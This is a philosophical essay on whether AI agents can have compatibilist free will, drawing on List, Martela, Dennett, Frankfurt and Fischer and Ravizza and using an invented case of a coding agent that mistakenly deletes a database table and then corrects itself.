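# Compatibilist agency in AI systems, and what regret and self-correction can show

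## What compatibilism is, and what happens when an AI agent corrects itself

Compatibilism is the view that free will, or responsible agency, can exist even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) observes that there has been very little discussion of whether an artificial system could have free will. Language model agents have made the question more pressing. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, and often memory, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. After making a mistake, some of these agents write that they regret it and go about the next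 task differently, which is roughly what people expect of a responsible adult.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, perhaps because a god wills them. Determinism does not imply this, because what people do may be among the causes of later events. It also does not imply that anyone could predict the future. In a chaotic system, every step follows strictly from the one before, but tiny initial differences grow until they ruin any forecast a finite observer could make. So the inability to predict what a piece of software will do next is not evidence that its behaviour is undetermined.

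Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two arguments for it. The first is that a person who acts freely could have done otherwise, but determinism allows only one future given the actual past and the laws of nature, so nobody could ever have done otherwise. The second is that a person who acts freely is the ultimate source of the act, but under determinism, conditions sufficient for the act existed long before the person was born. Incompatibilists who believe in free will have to reject determinism, and are called libertarians (unrelated to the political term). Hard determinists accept determinism and deny free will.

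Free-will scepticism is the family of views that doubt or deny that human beings have free will; hard determinism is its older form. According to Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, most present-day sceptics no longer rest their case on determinism. Many argue that indeterminism would threaten free will just as much. Others argue that luck pervades everything people do, or that ultimate responsibility would require a person to cause herself, which is impossible. By free will, they mean the control a person would need to deserve blame or praise simply for having done an act while understanding its moral status, whether or not the blame or praise does any good. A sceptic can therefore still favour sanctions that deter or rehabilitate.

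Some compatibilists hold that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true, while others hold that freedom doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In the classical version, which Thomas Hobbes put forward in the seventeenth century, a person is free when she does what she wants and nothing stops her. Later defenders added that she could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a girl named Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so she meets the condition. But she wasn't able to pick it up, because she could not have wanted to.

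The conditional is also far too easy for a machine to satisfy. A thermostat would have switched on the heating if someone had set it to a higher temperature. Compatibilists now look more closely at how an agent comes to act. According to Caruso and colleagues, the widely endorsed accounts focus on either responsiveness to reasons or a connection between the action and what the agent would endorse on reflection.

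Compatibilism is the majority view among philosophers. List cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which almost 60% of respondents described themselves as compatibilists, though that figure includes people who only leaned towards the view. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that 59.16% of 1,758 respondents to the question in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% the view that there is no free will. The question did not mention machines, and majority support does not prove that compatibilism is correct. But the argument that a computer cannot be free because its workings are deterministic relies on a premise most philosophers reject in the human case. List argues that if compatibilism is correct, deterministic hardware does not by itself exclude free will, in a brain or in a computer.

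### Four questions about one system

It is easy to confuse four questions about an AI system: whether it is an agent, whether it has free will, whether it is morally responsible for what it does, and whether it is conscious. An answer to one need not settle the others.

Most accounts that take artificial systems seriously treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton break it into seven capacities: representing the environment and one's own state, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning while monitoring oneself, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor has a little agency in this sense, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner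 that maps a room. Other philosophers require more. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Fourie contrasts such graded accounts with what he calls the standard view, on which an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional actions.

For List, an agent has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. He treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, since great apes plausibly have it but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Caruso and colleagues define free will as the control an agent needs to deserve blame, so for them free will and moral responsibility cannot be separated. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "free will" means. A person could accept that an AI system has free will in List's sense and still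 agree with the sceptics that no human or artificial agent ever deserves blame in their sense. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency. A corporation, for example, owns property, signs contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name, and courts need not first decide whether it is a moral agent.

A system is conscious, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. List regards consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since a system might choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. This is the mainstream approach, but its opponents include philosophers who think agency itself requires consciousness. If they are right, the question of whether a system has free will can't be separated from whether it is conscious. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think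 existing AI agents have subjective experience, though they add that very little is known about what it is or what it contributes.

### How a language model agent works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next one. If z_i is the score of token i, the usual conversion is

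p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token; a higher one spreads it more evenly. The program then samples, that is, it draws one token at random in accordance with the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. After the words "I should have made a", the token "backup" might have a probability of 0.8 and "copy" one of 0.1 (the figures are made up).

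The draw normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which is deterministic, so the same starting value and exactly the same arithmetic produce the same text. This matters little for free will, because compatibilists don't think free will requires real chance. Anyone who doubts that chance in the brain gives a person control should also doubt that randomness in a program gives an AI control.

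A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. The weights ordinarily stay the same throughout a conversation, so the model appears to remember earlier messages because it rereads them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the user sends a new message, Codex includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt. The prompt therefore keeps growing, but the context window limits its length. OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, including both input and output.

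Tools let the model affect more than text. A tool is ordinary software, such as a program that runs commands on a database. The model only produces text in an agreed format. The surrounding program recognises that text as a command, carries it out and adds the result to the context as input for the next call. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, count system instructions, tools, external data and the message history as parts of the context they have to manage.

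Because all this accumulates, developers look for ways to limit it. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares several, including compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary, and memory, which stores information outside the context and can be as simple as a text file. *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, describes instruction files that Anthropic's coding agent receives at the start of each session, and memory tools introduced later that let the agent decide when to read, write and update its notes.

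Training sets the weights in two broad stages. First, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The second stage is reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a score from human raters, from another model that imitates raters, or from an automatic check such as whether the code runs. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. After training, the weights usually don't change. Chai and Railton describe such models as static and mention an exception, test-time training, which lets an agent adapt during a task.

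### The deleted table: an invented example

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clear unused tables out of a database. The agent mistakes the table of customer records for an unused one and deletes it. Through one of its tools, the agent then receives an error message from the company's website. It writes, "I regret this; I should have made a backup." It finds a log of recent changes in the database and uses it to restore the table. The next time it has to delete a table, it makes a backup first.

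From the outside this looks like someone who has learned a lesson. At least four different things could have changed the behaviour.

If the second deletion comes later in the same session, the model's input may still contain the failed command, the error message and the apology, which can make a backup a more likely next step. The weights have not changed, so the caution is gone in a new session. It may also be lost within the same session if compaction produces a summary that omits the episode.

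The correction may instead be kept in a saved note. The agent, or a user, has put "always back up before deleting a table" into a memory file, and the software loads the file into every new session. The habit now lasts as long as the file does. If another agent that has never deleted anything is given the file, it may well start making backups too.

A third possibility is that an engineer who heard about the incident added a rule to the software around the model. The software now blocks every deletion unless a recent backup exists, or makes the backup itself. The model may be just as careless as before, and the backups would continue even if the company replaced the model.

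Finally, the developer may have retrained the model on episodes like this one and rewarded the runs in which it made a backup. That would change the weights, so the caution should appear even in an empty session with no note or rule. It should also appear in every copy of the new model, including copies at companies that never lost a table.

The improvement may also be due to chance. Because the program samples its tokens, an agent might make a backup in six out of ten such tasks and happen to skip it the first time. One better performance cannot rule this out, but repeating the task many times, with and without the suspected cause, would help.

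Compatibilists expect actions to have causes, so the mere fact that the improvement had one doesn't count against the agent. They ask whether the cause was of the right sort. If the engineer's rule caused the improvement, then the engineer saw the reason for caution and the software enforces it, so we learn almost nothing about the agent. If the text in the context caused it, the record of the loss affected what the agent did next, and the agent may have been responding to a reason. It would help to know whether the agent also skips the backup when the table is a scratch copy that nobody needs. If a note caused the improvement, much depends on who wrote it. Retraining may leave a lasting disposition, but the developer selected it, and compatibilists disagree about when a disposition with that kind of history is the agent's own.

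How much the expression of regret matters also depends on what caused the backup. If the cause was the engineer's rule, there would have been a backup before the second deletion even if the agent had written nothing, or had written that deleting the table was a good idea. If the cause was the text in the context, the apology could have contributed, but so could the record of the failed command. An experimenter could test whether the apology contributed by removing it from the transcript, leaving everything else in place, and running the second task again.

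List holds that free will belongs to the whole AI system, meaning the choice-making agent that the computer and its software implement, and not to the physical device. If that is right, a memory file that the agent writes and consults is arguably part of the agent, even though it is outside the model. The engineer's rule is harder to classify. It is part of the same running system, but it works by stopping the model from doing what it would otherwise have done. Whether that counts as the agent's self-control or as an external constraint depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

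## Free will as the best explanation of behaviour

List holds that free will belongs to a whole system, and he proposes to tell which systems have it by asking how we would best explain what they do. We explain why a person took an umbrella by citing what she believed about the weather and what she wanted, and we take it for granted that she could have left it at home. We explain the rain without mentioning beliefs, wants or alternatives. If we can explain an AI system's behaviour well only in the way we explain a person's, List thinks we have good reason to say that it has free will, even though it is a computer program.

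### The three conditions

In *The naturalistic case for free will part 2* (2019), List treats three conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for free will. The entity must be an intentional agent, able to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take different courses of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. On this account, rocks, tomatoes and armchairs lack free will because they aren't agents.

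He uses the courts as his guide. A judge who holds someone responsible for a premeditated crime asks whether the defendant was in full possession of his faculties, and she treats a sleepwalker who caused the same harm differently. She doesn't ask whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or had control over everything that formed his character.

On this account, a belief is a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions experience, and List regards it as largely an empirical question whether language models have states that play these roles.

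Some compatibilists would drop the requirement of alternative possibilities. Daniel Dennett cites Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thinks Luther still acted freely, because he was the author of what he did. List replies that Luther was able to recant but unwilling, because recanting would have meant abandoning his values.

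List also requires more than the conditional ability that Danielle has to pick up the blond puppy. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), he considers a newer proposal, on which people can do otherwise if they have a general disposition to succeed when they try. A pianist who freezes at an audition may still be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly, but there is little she can do at that moment to play better. So List insists that doing otherwise must be possible for the agent in its actual situation. On his project page *Free will, determinism, and chance*, he calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism". It is libertarian because free will requires an open future at the level of the agent, and compatibilist because this openness can exist even if physics is deterministic.

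### Evidence of agency, or its definition

The idea of testing for agency by looking at explanations comes from Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means explaining and predicting its behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and rational choice to it. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a coding agent tries to work out what the chips will do, while someone who takes the intentional stance reasons that the agent wants the program to run, believes that a missing file is stopping it, and will therefore create the file. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that we can usefully and voluminously predict from the intentional stance.

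List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. He keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency. If we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, we have a reason to believe that it is one, especially if we can't explain it well in any other way. Similarly, a driving licence is a reason to believe that its holder can drive, but having the licence isn't what being able to drive means. Physicists also treat the success of explanations based on gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

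List's version treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, so it allows for mistakes. Suppose a company scripts a chatbot with thousands of prepared replies, and its customers predict it very well by assuming that it wants to sell them insurance. If successful prediction were all there is to agency, it would be hard to see what the customers got wrong. On List's version, they had some reason to think the chatbot was an agent, but they would lose that reason once they saw the script. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly argues that anyone who judges whether a system is an agent must consider its architecture together with its behaviour.

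In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a post on The Brains Blog, List appeals to what philosophers of science call the naturalistic ontological attitude. On this view, we have good reason to take an entity or property to be real if our best explanations cannot do without it and postulating it is compatible with the rest of science. Physicists believe in particles and fields on these grounds, and biologists believe in cells. By this standard, the convenience of talking about goals is not enough to show that goals are real.

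List argues that explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires assumes that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, weighed them against her preferences and picked one. If she had only one option, her preferences would not explain her vote. People who ask why an AI system did something usually have an alternative in mind too. For example, they may ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

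### How a goal can make a difference

A sceptic may grant all this and still say that electrical signals move the machine and its "goals" move nothing. List's answer relies on an account of causation that he developed with the philosopher Peter Menzies. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
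2. If the agent had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote "yes", he would keep his arm down. With the same intention in slightly different circumstances, he would still raise it. His brain implements the intention, but the exact pattern of activity in his neurons is not the real cause of the movement, because the movement depends on the intention rather than on that pattern. Without that exact pattern, he would probably have had a close variant that also amounted to intending to vote "yes", and he would still have raised his arm.

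An AI system's goal can pass or fail in the same way. The coding agent from the example of the deleted table might have the goal of keeping data recoverable. This goal makes the difference to the backup if the agent would skip the backup without the goal, and with it would still make one if the table had another name or the request were worded differently. An experimenter can approximate both comparisons. She tells the agent that nobody will ever need the data, changes nothing else and checks whether the backups stop. Then she restores the goal and varies the incidental details. If the agent makes backups when it has the goal and stops when it doesn't, she has evidence that it controls them in List's sense. The goal doesn't make the difference if the backups depend instead on whether the request contains the word "production", whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

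### Four micro-states and two possible actions

We still need to explain how an agent could have more than one possible action when its program allows only one next state. Suppose the complete state of the agent's computer is one of four micro-states. The program is deterministic, so each micro-state has exactly one successor.

| Micro-state | Fixed successor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
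| m1 | s1 | makes a backup first |
| m2 | s2 | makes a backup first |
| m3 | s3 | deletes the table at once |
| m4 | s4 | deletes the table at once |

The system can also be described as an agent that wants to clear out the database, believes the table is unused, knows how to make a backup and has not yet decided whether to make one. All four micro-states fit this description and differ only in details such as the exact wording of an earlier message. Together they form one macro-state, M.

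Write A(m) for the action that follows micro-state m. An action is possible relative to a description if it follows from at least one micro-state that fits the description:

Possible given m1: {A(m1)} = {back up first}

Possible given M: {A(m1), A(m2), A(m3), A(m4)} = {back up first, delete at once}

The computer always follows its program, and only one thing can happen next given its micro-state, but two things can happen given only what the agent believes and wants. List holds that "it could have done otherwise" is a claim about an agent, so the possibilities that count are those consistent with the agent's beliefs and wants. His toy model on The Brains Blog, which has six time periods, gives the same result. Its histories branch at the macro-level but not at the micro-level, so a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

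This openness is compatible with causal control, which requires actions to follow reliably from the agent's states, if the openness comes before the agent forms an intention. M leaves open which intention the agent will form. Once the agent intends to make a backup, it is in a different macro-state, from which the backup should follow.

The openness isn't chance either, because the table contains no probabilities. There would still be two options if three of the four micro-states led to a backup. List distinguishes the options that an agent could choose from the one it will choose, often for intelligible reasons. For example, List's friends know that he doesn't care for alcoholic drinks and can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still has a choice.

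With random sampling, an agent may make a backup in one run and not in the next, even if its context is exactly the same. A program that made a backup whenever it drew an even random number would behave just as variably without choosing anything. At a temperature of zero, a language model always produces the highest-scoring token, but several micro-states still fit M and lead to different actions. The temperature setting therefore doesn't settle whether the agent has alternatives in List's sense.

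### Voyager and Spitenik

List sets out criteria and leaves open whether any current AI system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, thinks some do. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he applies List's conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that the only viable way to explain either one's behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

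*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that plays Minecraft using OpenAI's model GPT-4, without changing the model's weights. Minecraft has no fixed end goal; players explore a landscape, gather materials and craft tools from them. Voyager's software gives GPT-4 a text description of what the agent is carrying and what is nearby, and prompts it to propose the next task. GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task, and the game and the code interpreter return feedback on what went wrong. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, received an error message because Minecraft has no such item, and rewrote the program to craft a wooden axe. A separate instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the software saves the program in a library for later use. After four failed rounds, the software prompts GPT-4 for another task.

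It is natural to say that Voyager wanted an axe, wrongly believed that it could make one out of acacia, found out and changed its plan. When Wang and colleagues replaced the tasks GPT-4 proposed with random ones, Voyager discovered 93% fewer different items. When they removed the critic, which assesses results, it discovered 73% fewer. The choice of tasks and the assessment of results therefore clearly affect how well Voyager does. This is some support for causal control, but the researchers only removed pieces of software and counted items. A direct test would change a single goal and check whether the corresponding action changed. The researchers also ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1, so if Voyager has alternatives, hardly any of them come from random sampling.

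Spitenik gives Martela less support. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as a fictional killer drone with the cognitive function of today's unmanned aerial vehicles. Martela can stipulate how a fictional drone behaves, so Spitenik illustrates how a machine would meet the conditions but can't be evidence that any machine does.

Martela credits both systems with "functional free will", but he doesn't claim that they are conscious or have "physical free will", which would require their intentions to alter physical causal chains. In an interview with ZME Science, he said that something has functional free will if an outside observer can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. This is closer to Dennett's definition than to List's use of explanation as evidence. List regards Martela's approach as broadly consistent with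 his own, but he wouldn't distinguish functional from physical free will, because the distinction may suggest that functional free will is a lesser form. He thinks there is no physical free will, since only agents, described as agents, have free will.

Someone might object that Voyager does nothing on its own initiative. Wang and colleagues gave it the overarching goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and it wouldn't act unless somebody started the program. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should understand such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system can have free will during the phases in which it makes choices, even if a prompt has to start each phase. A hibernating animal is still an agent, although its agency is dormant for months.

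### Does any coarse description create alternatives?

Commenting on List's Brains Blog post, Jesús Zamora objects that the extra possibilities only reflect an incomplete description. Meteorologists could list the temperature, pressure and wind speed for every square metre of the Earth's surface and still be unable to say whether it will rain in a particular place tomorrow, but that wouldn't mean the atmosphere has several futures open to it. Zamora adds that if two systems are exact copies at the lowest level, they will behave identically at every level.

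List anticipates much of this in the post. Saying that the micro-state fixes what happens next only repeats that the system is deterministic at the micro-level. It remains true that the macro-state doesn't fix the next macro-state, which is what indeterminism at a higher level means. He also points out that there might be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have described a hypothetical but coherent world with an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, where the question of whether the world is deterministic can only be answered for a particular level. Free will also requires more than alternatives. The weather has no beliefs or goals, so it isn't a candidate, however open its future is.

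The exact copies are a bigger problem for AI. With humans they exist only in thought experiments, but an engineer can save an agent's complete state and run it again, and if nothing differs, the agent will delete the table every time. List can reply that this only shows what is possible for the computer, and that to learn what is possible for the agent we should vary the details while keeping its beliefs and goals the same. But if we do that, we might find that the agent makes a backup when the request ends with a full stop and deletes the table at once when it doesn't. The toy model counts these as two possible actions, though most people would call the difference a bug. It seems that branching adds to an agent's freedom only where the agent considers the options and acts on the result, so the case for free will has to rest mostly on intentional agency and causal control.

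Several philosophers deny that List has shown that even humans have real alternatives. List has said that his view would be refuted if physical determinism implied that agents can't do otherwise, and Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a probabilistic model meant to show, from List's own assumptions, that it does. *Compatibilist libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case", in which physical information bears on what is possible for the agent. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on the merely hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to leave behind. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that compatibilists can make good use of the different senses of "possible" but calls List's agent-level version questionable.

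List's approach is attractive because it avoids an unwelcome choice. According to *No easy compatibilism*, compatibilists who say that people could have done otherwise have had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and many philosophers are unwilling to do either. If List's critics are right, AI systems are no worse off than people. A compatibilist could still follow Dennett's treatment of Luther, drop the requirement that an agent could have done otherwise, and ask only about agency and control.

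### Chess programs and thermostats

List thinks it would be an over-interpretation to say that a simple chess program has free will. The program considers every legal move and plays the one its evaluation function scores highest, so it seems to have options and a goal, and its evaluation controls its move. But we can also describe it as a rule that assigns to each position exactly one next position, without mentioning options or goals. Similarly, we might say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, but we can explain it perfectly well as a mechanical device. List would ascribe free will only where treating the system as a choice-making agent is clearly better than not doing so.

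This works well for the thermostat. For a strong chess program, I doubt anyone could write out the rule that takes one position to the next without writing out the program itself. An opponent who wants to predict the program's next move does best to look for a good move.

 

List partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that if we need the evaluation function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choice from the description. He could add that free will comes in degrees on his view, and that the program's goals and options are very narrow. But then people must judge how much better the intentional explanation has to be, and they will draw the line in different places.

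### Better explanations of the mechanism

If we ascribe free will to a system because we can't explain its behaviour in any other way, it might seem to lose its free will once somebody finds a good mechanistic explanation, even if the system itself hasn't changed. List invites this reading when he writes that the ascription is warranted if a system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, since what is feasible depends on what we know.

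According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2019 book, *Why Free Will Is Real*, List holds that intentional explanations are better than any that biology, chemistry or physics offers now or could offer in future. He argues that they are more parsimonious and hold up better when circumstances change, so his main argument doesn't depend on ignorance of the physical details. The engineers who run a language model can already read every weight and activation. A complete record of the arithmetic would show how the computer arrived at the command to delete the table. But the owner of the database couldn't learn from it whether the agent would have spared the table if it had known what was in it, and she needs to know that before she uses the agent again.

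Research into the mechanism could also support the claim that the agent has free will. If researchers found an internal state that represents the agent's goal, and the agent's actions changed whenever they changed that state, they would have confirmed causal control. They might instead find that a few word associations explain the behaviour better than any goal does. In that case, List should say that the agent never had free will and that we misread the evidence. He accepts a similar risk for human beings. He writes that the kind of free will he defends would be refuted if our best theories of human behaviour ever described our psychology as deterministic.

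### Goals that come from the developer

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran accept that List's conditions are necessary for free will but deny that they are sufficient. They argue that the conditions capture only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without real-time human intervention. Strong free will, they argue, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which they think takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. They add that moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well. They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy. They also warn that if developers may call their products free, the developers will say "the system decided, not us" whenever something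 goes wrong.

List's two counterfactuals are meant to show that beliefs and goals can be causes, so the critics misread him when they accuse him of treating descriptions of these states as convenient summaries with no causal force. List can also answer the worry about blame, because he doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Martela, who believes AI agents already have free will, told ZME Science that the developer still carries the main responsibility. When a dog attacks a child, he said, we blame the dog and try to teach it better, but this doesn't excuse the owner.

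The critics also borrow the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane's argument that an agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. They argue that a goal a developer wrote originates with the developer. Compatibilists reject this requirement for human beings, who don't choose the upbringing that gave them their first goals, and it would be odd to apply it only to machines.

The point about revising goals is harder to answer. A person can come to think that the career she has pursued for twenty years wasn't worth pursuing. Voyager can give up on an axe and choose its next task, but it can't give up on discovering diverse things, because its software puts that instruction into the prompt every time it asks for a task. List could say that this makes Voyager's free will narrower than a person's, while the critics would say that what Voyager has isn't free will. That disagreement is about a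 word, but there is also a substantive question of whether an agent that can't care about its ends can choose freely among the means.

### The deleted table

Self-correction matters to List's account because it is evidence that beliefs and goals guide the agent's behaviour. The simplest explanation of why the agent in the example restored the customer table is that it wanted a tidy, working database all along and its belief about the table changed. A thermostat also corrects errors by turning the heating back on when the room gets cold, but one fixed rule explains everything it does. The more varied the means an agent uses to reach a goal, the stronger the case for an intentional explanation. The coding agent, for example, might have looked for an archived copy if there had been no log of recent changes, and asked the owner for a copy if there had been no archive. We could predict all of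 these actions by supposing that it wanted the data back.

The later backup supports the same explanation only if it depends on the agent's goals. A backup forced by the engineer's rule does not depend on them. Even if the rule counts as part of the agent, the agent is then about as sophisticated as a thermostat when it comes to backups. A saved note, or the record of the accident in the context, can lead to a backup through the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent reads that deletions can go wrong, wants to avoid a loss and so makes a backup. Retraining can also produce a backup that meets List's conditions, because they concern what the agent's states do now, however those states arose.

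Free will as List defines it doesn't require regret, and an agent doesn't acquire it by apologising or making amends. If the coding agent met the three conditions, it probably met them when it deleted the customer table, which would make the deletion a free choice based on a false belief. Whether it did depends on how it behaves over many deletions when someone varies its goals and the incidental details separately. If the results favour the intentional explanation, the agent has a narrow sort of free will on List's account. It would still not be to blame for the lost records unless it were also capable of moral thought.

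## Responding to reasons

If Dennett is right about Luther, a person can act freely without being able to do anything else, so compatibilists need another way to tell free acts from unfree ones. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that whether an act is free depends on whether the process that led to it was sensitive to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many regard their theory as the gold standard for contemporary compatibilism. It is also easier to try out on AI agents than most theories of free will, because an experimenter can change an agent's reasons and see whether its choices change too.

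### Jones and Black

The theory builds on Harry Frankfurt's argument in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt thinks the principle seems plausible because in familiar cases, such as coercion and hypnosis, whatever removes the person's alternatives also makes him act. In his own examples, something removes the person's alternatives without making him act.

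Suppose Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts only because of the threat, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to move him.

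A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who watches Jones make up his mind and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against what Black wants. Black can tell this from a twitch in Jones's face, and he can use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain to intervene. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because Black's readiness to intervene had no effect on what Jones did.

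Engineers build something like Black whenever they put a safeguard around an AI agent. In the example of the deleted table, the engineer's rule guarantees a backup before any deletion. Suppose the agent reads the record of the accident and makes a backup before the rule is triggered. The agent couldn't have deleted the table without a backup, but the rule didn't produce this one. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the backup is still fully the agent's doing.

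Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases work. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that they all need something that could make an agent perform an action he can't avoid, which she thinks is inconsistent with our concept of acting. The engineer's rule illustrates her point, since a backup that the software makes isn't the agent's action. If she is right, Jones did have an alternative, because he could have failed to act at all.

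In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) answers a related objection. He considers someone who has no alternatives and assumes, for the sake of argument, that this person therefore isn't responsible. He then adds the possibility that the person might have blushed involuntarily, and that a neurosurgeon who saw the blush would have intervened. Fischer finds it very implausible that such a slight alternative could make the person responsible, though he doesn't claim that this is decisive.

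### From the agent to the mechanism

Fischer calls the ability to choose and do otherwise "regulative control". Jones lacks it, but he still has "guidance control", because he steers his own behaviour. Fischer's position, semicompatibilism, is that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, so responsibility is compatible with determinism even if determinism rules out regulative control.

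Someone can have guidance control even if he wouldn't act differently given a good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the musician Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo. Left alone, he would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. But Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo and will secretly manipulate Zappa if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would keep playing the banjo even if Hendrix asked for the guitar, so he isn't responsive to that reason. Yet he is playing freely, because Garcia hasn't done anything.

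Fischer's solution is to look only at the part of Zappa that actually produced his playing, which Fischer calls the mechanism. We then consider what that mechanism would have done if Garcia had been absent and Hendrix had made his request. According to Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The definition requires the mechanism to be the agent's own partly because somebody might have implanted it.

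### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Being responsive to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise that a fact counts for or against doing something. Reactivity is the ability to choose and act on that recognition. To see how much of each the theory requires, let S be the set of possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. Let R be the scenarios in S in which the agent recognises that reason, and A the scenarios in R in which it does otherwise for that reason.

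Weak responsiveness: A contains at least one scenario

Moderate responsiveness: R forms an understandable pattern and includes some moral reasons, and A contains at least one scenario

Strong responsiveness: A = S

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give weak responsiveness as a first approximation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* explains why they moved to the moderate version. Weak responsiveness is too easy to satisfy, because even someone with a very limited or insane sensitivity to reasons could have it. Requiring strong responsiveness would free anyone who knowingly does wrong from responsibility, because such a person fails to act on a sufficient reason.

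To illustrate why responsibility requires a pattern of receptivity to reasons, Todd and Tognazzini describe a person who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise $5 million as too much, which shows some receptivity. But if she wouldn't recognise $6 million as too much, and has no sensible explanation for this, we should doubt that she is responsible for buying the ticket.

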